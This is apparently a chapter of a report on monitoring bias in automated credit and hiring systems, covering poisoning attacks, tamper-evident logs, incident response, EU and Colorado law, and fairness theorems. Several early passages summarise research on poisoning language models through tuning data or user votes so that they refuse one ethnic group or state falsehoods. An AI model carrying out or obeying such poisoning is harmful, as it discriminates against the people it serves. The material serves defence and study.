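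No training method can rule out this worst case, but the proof uses a specially constructed problem and an attacker who knows all the data and the training method. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) reaches a more optimistic conclusion for models allowed to make some decisions at random, although such models would face the same objections as random loan approvals. Training for fairness is not a sufficient defence in practice either. In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021), Van, Du and colleagues successfully attacked models trained to satisfy criteria such as demographic parity and equalised odds.

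The attacks with the most dramatic results would be easy to notice. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, tested an attack on three datasets and four kinds of model. In 4 of the 12 combinations, the gap in error rates reached its maximum of 100 points. However, they added one false record for every real one, and accuracy fell by at least 18 points in 11 of the 12 combinations, a drop that an ordinary release test would catch.

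Smaller attacks are harder to spot, especially when several organisations, such as banks, train a model together. In federated learning, each bank trains the model on its own customers' records and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured what happened when one or two participants deliberately sent biased changes. The researchers used the Adult income data and compared several ways of combining the changes, including two designed for fairness, FairFed and FairTrade.

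| Gap in selection rates, in points | No attack | One malicious participant | Two malicious participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 37.1 | 44.3 | 49.8 |
| FairFed | 36.8 | 44.2 | 49.8 |
| FairTrade | 2.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

Accuracy stayed at about 70% to 72% throughout, so tracking it would not have revealed the bias. FairFed, which weights participants by how close their gaps are to the overall gap, offered almost no protection. FairTrade, which has each participant balance accuracy against fairness during training, kept the gap small. Kasyap and colleagues also report that one participant could increase bias by up to 90%, but when bias rose by about that much in their results, accuracy fell from 72% to 60%.

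Language models can learn bias from a small amount of bad tuning data. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) corrupted 1% of the data used to tune a medical chatbot. The chatbot then refused questions from patients of one ethnicity much more often, which created a 23-point gap in the rate of helpful answers. In a tool for selecting CVs, a similar attack produced a 27-point gap against graduates of one university. Filters that look for harmful text would miss this kind of bias, because a polite refusal contains none. A deployer should therefore compare refusal rates between groups as well as the content of answers.

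Some providers also train on users' votes for or against a model's answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an ordinary user who could only write requests and vote. With 200 bad examples among 2,000, the model chose a false statement in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. The number of bad examples mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 bad examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%.

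The model rarely stated the false facts when it had to answer in its own words, but the same approach made it write insecure code in 60% of open-ended tests. Hillel and colleagues used small open models and did not test for bias between groups. Their results show that votes can change more than a model's style, so a few users might also be able to change how it treats a group.

### Keeping bad data out

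The first defence is provenance, a record of where each piece of training data came from, who entered it and when. If a loan broker turns out to have submitted false incomes, the lender can find every model version trained on that broker's records, remove all of the records and retrain. Konstantinov and Lampert also stress strict data collection, because no later step in training can reliably undo the damage done by bad data.

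Staff can then keep new records out of the training data until they have checked them. A lender, for example, might check that each reported repayment reached its accounts. The delay matters little to a lender that already waits a year for outcomes, but it slows down a service that learns from daily feedback.

A lender or provider can also limit how much any one source contributes. For votes, the results of Hillel and colleagues suggest capping each user at a fixed number rather than a percentage of all votes, because 1% of a million votes is still 10,000. An attacker may open many accounts to get around the cap, so the provider needs to look for accounts that vote in suspiciously similar ways.

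In federated learning, the server can give less weight to participants whose models are more biased. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, set each participant's weight in proportion to

η − gap

where the gap is the difference in true positive rates, measured from 0 to 1, and η is a number slightly above 1. Suppose η is 1.01 and three banks report gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Their scores are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.41, so the third bank gets 20% of the total weight instead of a third. The server also limits the size of each change, because a bank with little weight could otherwise compensate by sending a very large one.

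On Taiwanese credit data, this cut the attacker's weight by 41% to 54% in tests where the attack lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. It failed on the Adult data because the honest participants' models were already very unfair. If two honest banks have gaps of 0.5 and the attacker has one of 0.4, the attacker gets the most weight, 37%. The method also relies on participants to report their gaps honestly, which a malicious bank has no reason to do. Trivedi and colleagues say the most important experiment missing from their paper is a comparison with FairTrade.

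Finally, the lender can train one model with the new data and one without, and compare them on a trusted set of cases that staff have verified and very few people can edit. The comparison has to cover each group separately, because harm to a small group barely changes the overall figures. A difference is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack, because the trusted set may be out of date, for example if it predates a recession.

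These checks also catch honest mistakes. Solans and colleagues give the example of people who systematically mislabel photographs of faces with a certain skin colour. A model learns from such errors whether or not anyone intended them.

### Logs that reveal changes

In an ordinary database, an administrator may be able to rewrite an old decision without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. The technique is older than modern AI, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out. It usually relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Changing one character produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code.

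In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry and on the code before it:

codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

where H is the hash function. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant whom the model would have approved, and a manager later changes the entry to hide this. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original code | Code recalculated after the change |
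|---|---|---|
| 1. Application 20417, score 0.3, approved by officer | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Application 20418, score 0.5, refused by officer (changed to "approved") | a94b | 03d8 |
| 3. Application 20419, score 0.9, approved | 52f0 | e6b7 |

An auditor recalculates the codes in order and finds that the second does not match the one in the log. If the manager also replaces the second code, the third no longer matches, because the lender calculated it from a94b.

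A manager who controls the whole log could recalculate every later code as well, or delete the last few entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. To detect this, the lender needs to keep the number of entries and the latest code somewhere else. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a system that stores them in a separate file, but on the same computer, where an intruder might change both the file and the log. *Mandato* (2026) proposes regular checkpoints with a trusted time stamp, so an auditor can verify the log without trusting the company that keeps it. With daily checkpoints, a manager could still rewrite entries made since the last one.

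A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If an officer gives a false reason for a refusal, the chain preserves that false reason. It also cannot prove that every application was logged, because an application that was never entered leaves no gap in the codes. The lender can look for missing entries by comparing the log with an independent count. If its website received 2,000 applications and the log contains 1,990, the lender needs to account for the other ten.

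Entries can also go missing by accident when a system is busy. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) therefore examines whether a log stays complete and fast under real load, as well as whether anyone can alter it. The paper also cites guidance that a system should create each record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it later.

### Protecting data on group membership

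A leaked list of applicants' ethnicity or religion could expose them to the discrimination that the lender collected the data to prevent. Storing group membership in a separate table that loan officers cannot read also limits the damage from a leak, because someone who steals the decision log does not learn anyone's group. The lender should set access by role, so that only the monitoring program can read both the log and the table, and staff see only group totals.

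*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text on an EU website, warns that an attacker may be able to work out from a model's answers whether a particular person was in its training data, and recommends simulating such attacks in regular privacy audits. Such attacks matter most when everyone in the data shares a sensitive characteristic, such as a disability, because an attacker who learns that a person is in the dataset also learns that they have that characteristic.

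Reports can protect individuals by leaving out figures for any group below a minimum size, such as 10 people, but readers may be able to work out the missing figures. If a report gives 200 applicants in total and 197 in group A, readers can calculate that the only other group has 3. Frequent updates to a running total cause a similar problem, because the difference between two days' figures can reveal one new applicant's group and the lender's decision. Publishing quarterly figures that do not overlap reduces this risk.

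A minimum group size for reporting also hides how the lender treats the smallest groups, whose statistics are already the least reliable. The lender can combine data from several quarters until a group is large enough to report, and use the full figures in its internal monitoring in the meantime.

### Deleting data and auditing later

Deleting applicants' data early protects them from leaks by giving thieves and curious employees less time to find it, but it can make later audits impossible. If a lender deletes records of group membership after one year, it can't compare the groups' final repayment on three-year loans.

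As a compromise, the lender could keep totals after deleting the individual records. For each month and model version, it could store the number of people in each group with each score, decision and outcome. In the earlier example, counts for four scores and two groups were enough to calculate the selection rates at any threshold. The lender would still need to protect very small counts. The totals also cannot be used to answer questions that nobody anticipated, such as how the system treated older women if the lender stored age and sex separately. An outside auditor should check the totals against the individual records before the lender deletes them.

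Deletion also conflicts with a hash chain, because removing a person's data from an old entry changes that entry's hash. *Mandato* avoids this by putting only a hash of the sensitive value in the log, so the lender can keep the value elsewhere and delete it later without breaking the chain. For group membership, the lender has to hash the value together with a long random number. Otherwise an intruder could hash "group A" and "group B" and see which result matches. When the lender deletes the value, it also deletes the random number.

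### Signed versions and separate duties

An intruder who can replace a model file may also be able to replace the hash that the lender recorded as the file's fingerprint. To prevent this, the person who approves a release digitally signs the hash with a secret key, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key before it loads the model. The intruder cannot sign a replacement without the secret key.

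The signature should also cover the threshold, the data-processing software and any prompt, since changing any of these can alter who gets a loan. A deployer that rents a language model can sign its own prompt and settings but usually cannot check the provider's model file. A signature shows that someone with the key approved a version, but the version may still be unfair, or someone may have stolen the key.

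Signing adds little protection if the person who trains a model can also approve it. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, therefore includes separation of duties as well as protection of audit records. A lender could divide the work as follows.

| Role | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train a model and propose a release | Approve the release or edit the trusted set |
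| Approver | Run the release test and sign the version | Change the model or its training data |
| Monitoring analyst | Compare groups and investigate alarms | Change the system's threshold or the monitor's tolerance alone |
| Log administrator | Keep the log running and make backups | Hold the only copy of the checkpoints |

The monitor needs the same protection as the model. Somebody who raises its tolerance from 5 points to 15 can silence an alarm without changing any decisions, so any change to its settings should need a second person's approval and appear in the log. A monitor that has stopped running also raises no alarms, so the lender can have it send a daily signal and occasionally test it on a copy of the log altered to contain a gap it should flag.

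Separating duties does not stop two people from colluding, and it can delay an urgent repair. A small company may also not have enough staff to divide the roles. A lender can reduce the delay by letting one person restore an earlier signed version of the model that someone else has already approved, while still requiring two people for anything new. If poisoned data caused the problem, that person needs the provenance records to find a version trained before the bad data arrived.

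## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

Signed versions and separate duties make it harder for one person to change a system unnoticed, but someone still has to act when a monitor finds a gap. At workshops that Rao and colleagues ran for NIST in 2025, practitioners asked who should monitor the system, who is responsible for putting incidents right, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An organisation needs answers before the first alarm, because the system keeps making decisions while staff work out who should act.

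### Assigning the decisions

A lender could assign the main decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which disparity to monitor, and how large a gap to tolerate | A senior manager, advised by lawyers, statisticians and people the system affects | The choice trades some people's interests against others' |
| Whether an alarm is real, and what caused it | A named analyst with a named deputy | An alarm sent to a shared inbox may reach nobody |
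| Whether to restrict or stop the system | A duty manager outside the team that built it | Developers may be reluctant to stop their own system |
| Whom to inform | A compliance officer | Applicants, providers and regulators need different information by different dates |
| When to close the case | Someone who did not make the repair | People tend to overrate their own repairs |

A small firm can give one person several of these jobs, but someone else should close the case. If the lender licenses its model from a provider, it needs the provider's help to repair the model, so their contract should name a contact on each side and set how quickly each must respond.

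### One alarm, from detection to remedy

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the lender every week, and the gap in selection rates is normally 12 points. A software update then stops the system from reading self-employment income. Group B has many self-employed members, so its selection rate falls from 44% to 39%, while group A's barely changes. The monitor raises an alarm after three weeks, when the fault has already caused about 150 extra refusals in group B. The lender's policy sets these deadlines, counted from the alarm.

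| Deadline | Action | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | The analyst checks that the monitor is working and opens a case | The alarm, the monitor's settings and the model version |
| 1 day | The analyst traces the gap to the update, and the duty manager sends applications with missing income to loan officers | The evidence, the decision and the time it took effect |
| 2 days | The compliance officer tells the provider and checks whether the law requires a report | The messages and the legal reasoning |
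| 1 week | Engineers repair the software, and the approver tests and signs the new version | Test results for each group |
| 2 weeks | The lender reconsiders everyone it has refused since the update | The old and new decisions |
| 30 days | The lender writes to those it should have approved and offers them a loan | The letters and replies |
| 90 days | A reviewer checks that the gap has stayed near 12 points and closes the case | The latest figures and any remaining problems |

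The reconsideration has to include group A because the fault also hurt its self-employed members. By then, some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and a late offer does not repay the extra interest. If only a committee that meets once a month could restrict the system, a four-week wait would add another 200 refusals in group B. The original 12-point gap remains after the case is closed, and the senior manager has to justify it separately.

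### Complaints and appeals

An applicant who sees that her refusal letter lists half her actual income can report the error before any statistical monitor could detect it. Complaints can also come from groups the lender does not track, such as people with a disability. For complaints to be useful, the lender has to store each one with the application's key, so that an analyst can see whether several involve the same model version or data source.

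But complaints are a poor measure of disparity because people differ in how readily they complain. In the earlier example, the lender refused 120 people in group A and 80 in group B who would have repaid. If 20% of those in group A appeal but only 5% of those in group B do, the lender receives 24 justified appeals from A and 4 from B. Judged by appeals, there appear to be six times as many mistakes in group A as in group B, when the true ratio is 1.5.

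According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, people may not report problems if reporting is too much work or they do not know they can. A workshop participant added that pop-up surveys tend to attract only unhappy users. To correct for this, the lender can also have staff review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If staff reverse a similar share of these as they do of appealed refusals, the appeals process is missing many of the people it should help.

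### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues published NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops with people from companies, universities and federal agencies, and sorted monitoring into six categories. The last column of this table shows how each category applies to the lender.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | True positive rates in each group |
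| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Failures of the income feed |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether staff overrides widen the gap |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Tampering with repayment records |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Whether refusal notices go out on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Whether one group is losing access to credit |

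Bias has no category of its own. The closest is large-scale impacts, where a participant asked how to make sure that certain groups do not suffer a disproportionate share of harmful events. But the causes of a disparity can fall under any of the six categories, as the examples show. If an organisation gave each category to a different team, every team could do its job without anyone comparing the groups.

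Practitioners named obstacles that would affect all six kinds of monitoring. They lacked trusted standards and were often unsure what to measure. Each company in a supply chain saw only part of the system, and privacy promises or trade secrets could prevent it from sharing what it knew. Monitoring also costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. One participant said customers had no reason to pay for monitoring unless they wanted it. Others saw few incentives to report incidents.

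These accounts help explain why monitoring is hard, but they cannot show how common each obstacle is. The participants were not a random sample, and the organisers worked from notes rather than recordings. The study also focuses on generative AI, so some obstacles may matter less to a lender with a simple scoring model.

### The EU AI Act, article by article

The AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, which include those for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness.

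| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Examine training and test data for bias that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 15 | Provider | If the system keeps learning after release, reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs |
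| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |
| 43 | Provider | Assess the system again after a substantial modification |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 10 does not name a fairness criterion or a maximum gap between groups, so two providers could examine the same data, choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions about whether they had a problem. Article 15 addresses feedback loops in systems that keep learning. A model that stays fixed between occasional retrainings may not count as one of these, although its decisions can also shape its next training set.

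Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is too short to learn whether a three-year loan was repaid. Banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law, which may require them to keep logs longer. But an employer that kept logs only for the minimum period could delete them before a pattern of bias appeared. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

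Article 72 requires each provider to have a monitoring plan. The amended text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, says monitoring data may come from deployers or other sources and must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Financial institutions can build monitoring into the procedures financial law already requires, if the level of protection is equivalent. Liu notes that Article 72 does not specify what should trigger a review, so a provider could collect evidence of a widening gap for months without having decided in advance when to act on it.

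The deadline for reporting a serious incident is clearer. Providers normally have 15 days, or 10 if someone has died and two if the incident is widespread or especially severe, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination can qualify, but a monitor's alarm alone would not establish that illegal discrimination had occurred. The lender's two-day deadline for legal assessment leaves time to investigate and tell the provider.

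A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The provider of a system that keeps learning can describe changes in advance and then make them without a new assessment. For most hiring and credit systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. A deployer that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider. Before retraining a licensed credit model, a bank should therefore find out whether it would become responsible for the whole list above.

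### Later dates and missing standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start for hiring, education and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. (Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, instead lists 2 August 2026 as the start of monitoring and incident reporting for some of these products, so their makers should check the amended text.)

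Help for providers will also come later and in a weaker form. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a template. That is only three months before the duties begin for lenders and employers.

The European Union says in the preamble to the amending regulation that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities have made compliance more burdensome than it expected. One of the standards still in draft, prEN 18283, deals with managing bias. Once the Commission has listed a final standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers can use a draft as a guide, but following it doesn't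 give them that presumption.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required organisations to take reasonable steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Deployers would have had to assess a system's impact when they introduced it, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification (Liu). The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague (CFO Dive). On 27 April a federal court temporarily stopped enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

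Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, on 14 May 2026. It drops the annual impact assessments and compulsory risk management programmes, Mondaq notes, and no longer mentions algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law, but in November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave its start date as 1 January 2027.

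Under Colorado's new law, if an automated tool materially influences a refusal, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The person refused can ask for the data used, correct factual errors and request human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Developers must tell deployers about material updates, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years.

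These rights would help the self-employed applicant whose income was missing, because she could see the error and correct it. They would do less for someone whose data were right but whose score was too low, since a person cannot tell from one refusal that the model scores a whole group too low. The rights to notice, explanation and review do not require the lender to compare groups. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a claimant may have to sue to obtain that comparison.

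The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in the version the Senate amended on 6 May, requires deployers to offer human review of a decision only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not simply default to the system's output. The bill's definitions exclude advertising and tools that only summarise information for human review. A language model that emphasised one applicant's missed payments and omitted another's could therefore fall outside the law if it did not also score or recommend applicants.

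Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix a correctable violation. The Senate's version makes an exception for knowing or repeated violations.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but cover fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's apply when the output is a nontrivial factor that affects the decision. A lender whose officers understand the score, examine the other evidence and can change the result could be exempt in California but covered in Colorado. Where California's rules apply, businesses generally have to let people opt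 out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

### US federal policy

An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible, and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on employment law follows that policy. Lenders and employers therefore have less reason to fear federal action over an unexplained gap in outcomes between groups, although state laws and private lawsuits remain. This weakens one motive for monitoring and may also discourage firms from keeping figures that a claimant could use against them.

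The federal government sets stricter requirements for its own use of AI. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, which sets requirements for continuous monitoring by federal agencies. For AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety, agencies must also test the system before use, assess its impact and offer people a way to appeal, unless an official grants a waiver.

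A separate executive order, from July 2025, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Bias in this sense differs from most of the disparities described so far. A model could give balanced answers about politics and still suggest smaller loans to people with certain names, so an agency would need to test for both.

### Contract terms on model changes

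A deployer cannot repeat its tests after an update it does not know about. Colorado's new law will help, but the Senate's version required notice only "within a reasonable time" and did not say that it must come before the update. Developers could give notice through published release notes if they told each deployer directly where to find them. The notice covers changes that a developer knows, or should know, are likely to affect the system's outputs or performance in ways that matter for its intended use. A developer that never checks how the system performs for a small group might miss a change that harms that group but does not affect average performance.

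A lender can ask for more in its contract. Useful terms include 60 days' notice of a new version, access to both the old and new versions during that time, a version identifier with every answer, and the provider's own test results for each group. Access to both versions matters most, because without it the lender cannot run the two models on the same applicants. A large bank has a better chance of getting these terms than a small credit union.

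Contracts also decide who pays when something goes wrong. Under Colorado's law, courts divide fault for discrimination between developer and deployer. Mondaq reports that the law also voids clauses that would make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. In the Senate's version, a developer was liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. A lender that used a marketing model to approve loans would therefore bear the liability itself.

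### The FDA's plans for updating medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

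The manufacturer of a sepsis alert could, for example, plan to retrain the model every year and release each new version only if the true positive rate falls by no more than 2 points in any group. If the rate fell further than that for Black patients, the manufacturer could not release that version under the plan. Adding laboratory results that the plan did not mention would generally require a new review, which could catch the kind of harm to untested patients described earlier.

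The approach lets the manufacturer update an outdated model, but not change it freely. Its value for reducing bias depends on whether the plan's tests cover each group separately.

### Less bias or more paperwork?

Business groups argue that legal duties can impose large costs for an unknown benefit. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that Colorado has not estimated the cost of its rules and will finish them shortly before they take effect. The Chamber wants at least 12 months to prepare. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

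Some evidence from practice supports the complaint about paperwork. One participant in NIST's workshops said compliance procedures could delay field studies by months, even when the studies were exempt from ethics rules on human subjects. Other participants raised Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve the number itself. New York's audit law for hiring tools requires employers to publish a ratio but not to improve it.

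But voluntary monitoring has its own weakness. Participants in the same workshops said AI companies have too few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people. The closest evidence to a direct comparison between required and voluntary efforts comes from tests of Meta's advertising system. The system worked well for housing advertisements, where the settlement set targets, but much less well for job and credit advertisements, which Meta had added voluntarily. These were a few tests at one company, and Meta may have had technical reasons for the difference, but the results suggest that requiring a company to reach a measured result can change a system more than a voluntary commitment does.

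Legal duties can also require a check at a specific moment. Liu mentions a 2024 settlement under which SafeRent Solutions must have a third party validate any new screening score before using it. A company would struggle to meet this condition with a policy document alone, but the condition does not cover what happens after release. Annual audits fall on dates unrelated to the risk, and a rule that requires checks only when the system changes would have missed the drift in Cook County's southern suburbs.

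Enforcement may matter as much as the law's wording. The Senate's version of Colorado's bill set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first year and assumed that the attorney general's department would need the equivalent of 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. That would pay for answering some complaints, but hardly for examining many companies' records. From 2028, that version also required the attorney general to report each year how many cases the department had brought and how many companies had failed to correct violations in time. Those figures will measure enforcement, but to find out whether the law reduced bias, researchers would also need each group's selection and error rates from before and after January 2027, which the law does not require companies to calculate.

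## Why bias cannot be removed entirely

A lender that knew every group's selection and error rates for every month still could not remove all bias from its system. Some fairness criteria are mathematically incompatible. Some errors are in the outcome records, so comparing predictions with those records cannot reveal them. People who agree on the figures can also disagree about which ones should be equal across groups. More monitoring cannot make incompatible criteria compatible. It helps with faulty records only if it adds a different kind of data, and it settles disagreements only when they are about facts.

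### The equation behind the conflict

Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. The system correctly approves TPR × p × N of them and wrongly approves FPR × (1 − p) × N. With PPV standing for precision, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong approvals for each correct one. Therefore

FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The lender's group A has a base rate of 60%, precision of 85.7% and a true positive rate of 80%, so its false positive rate is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B to have the same precision and true positive rate with a base rate of 40%, its false positive rate must be 2/3 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 8.9%. The lender would have to approve 53 of group B's 600 non-repayers instead of 120, and would no longer satisfy equalised odds. If it kept group B's false positive rate at 20%, matching A's precision would require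 a true positive rate of 180%, which is impossible. It could instead lower A's precision to B's by approving 180 of A's non-repayers instead of 80, but this would not help group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to show that a system with equal precision cannot also have equal true and false positive rates when base rates differ. The exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. (For yes-or-no decisions, it is enough that the system has no false positives, because precision is then 100% and the false positive rate zero in both groups.)

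Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The reason is short. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome, since ten people with a score of 0.3 include three who have it. If x is the average score of repayers and y the average score of non-repayers, then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which means that

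p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If scores are calibrated and the average score for repayers is the same in both groups, as is the average for non-repayers, then both groups must have the same repayment rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every repayer scores 1 and every non-repayer scores 0. The lender's scores are calibrated, but repayers average 0.76 in group A and 0.66 in group B, while non-repayers average 0.36 and 0.22.

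Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem assumes that the decision-maker already knows the exact probability of the outcome for people with each set of recorded features. Collecting more cases of the same kind therefore would not change the result. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign, so replacing the model with loan officers would not change it either.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist. It also shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group membership from a model's inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves inputs that cannot predict the outcome.

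### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Flores and colleagues showed that its scores were calibrated.

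Both sides had correct figures. Chouldechova reanalysed 6,150 of the defendants and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. The ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders was therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even if precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The true positive rate was higher for Black defendants, which widened the difference. Some critics said ProPublica's high-risk threshold of 4 on a ten-point scale was too low and preferred 7, but the gap in false positive rates was still large at 7.

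The equation does not show that COMPAS is unbiased. Northpointe could have equalised the error rates and given up predictive parity, so keeping predictive parity was a choice. The base rates are also open to question, because a record of reoffending depends on an arrest, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol.

### How much room a tolerance leaves

Most organisations do not require exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. It does not settle how far the data can be from those conditions at a tolerance of, say, 5 points.

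Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that a model can often satisfy several fairness criteria at once if small differences between groups are allowed. They compared false negative rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses), false positive rates and precision. Allowing differences of up to 5 percentage points, they found many combinations of rates that satisfied all three criteria when the groups' base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20. They found more such combinations when base rates were close to 50% and when the model was more precise.

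The lender's base rates differ by 20 points, and its present model narrowly fails to keep every gap between the groups within the 5-point tolerance. If group A's true positive rate stays at 80% and its false positive rate at 20%, the most favourable rates that the tolerance allows group B are 85% and 15%, and group B's precision is still 6.6 points lower. A better model could meet the tolerance. For example, if both groups had a true positive rate of 80%, and the false positive rates were 15% in group A and 10% in group B, precision would be 88.9% and 84.2%, and every gap would be within 5 points.

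Bell and colleagues then looked for such solutions in five real datasets, covering 32 combinations of dataset, outcome and group characteristic. For each combination, they tested whether they could select a given share of the people and keep all three measures within a small margin without reducing precision. Only three combinations had no solution at any share they tried. The table gives five examples.

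| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | Shares selected at which all three criteria could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, US | Women, men | 44%, 49% | All |
| Travel time to work, US | Four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes risk, Bangladesh | Women, men | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, Ukraine | Rural, urban students | 27%, 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, Ukraine | Women, men | 4%, 11% | None |

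The last row has a gap of only 6 points, yet no solution exists because the outcome is rare in both groups.

These results show less than the title suggests, because the program that searched for solutions had access to everyone's true outcome. It established that a suitable selection existed but did not find a model that could make it. Bell and colleagues call finding such a model the main open problem. They also used samples of the larger datasets to keep the computation manageable. Dividing people by both race and sex usually widens the largest gap in base rates between groups, which leaves fewer solutions.

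Another compromise is to satisfy different fairness criteria at different stages. The lender already does this, since its scores are calibrated and its decisions, at a threshold of 0.4, satisfy equalised odds, although the precision of those decisions still differs between groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites work by Reich and Vijaykumar on when this combination is possible.

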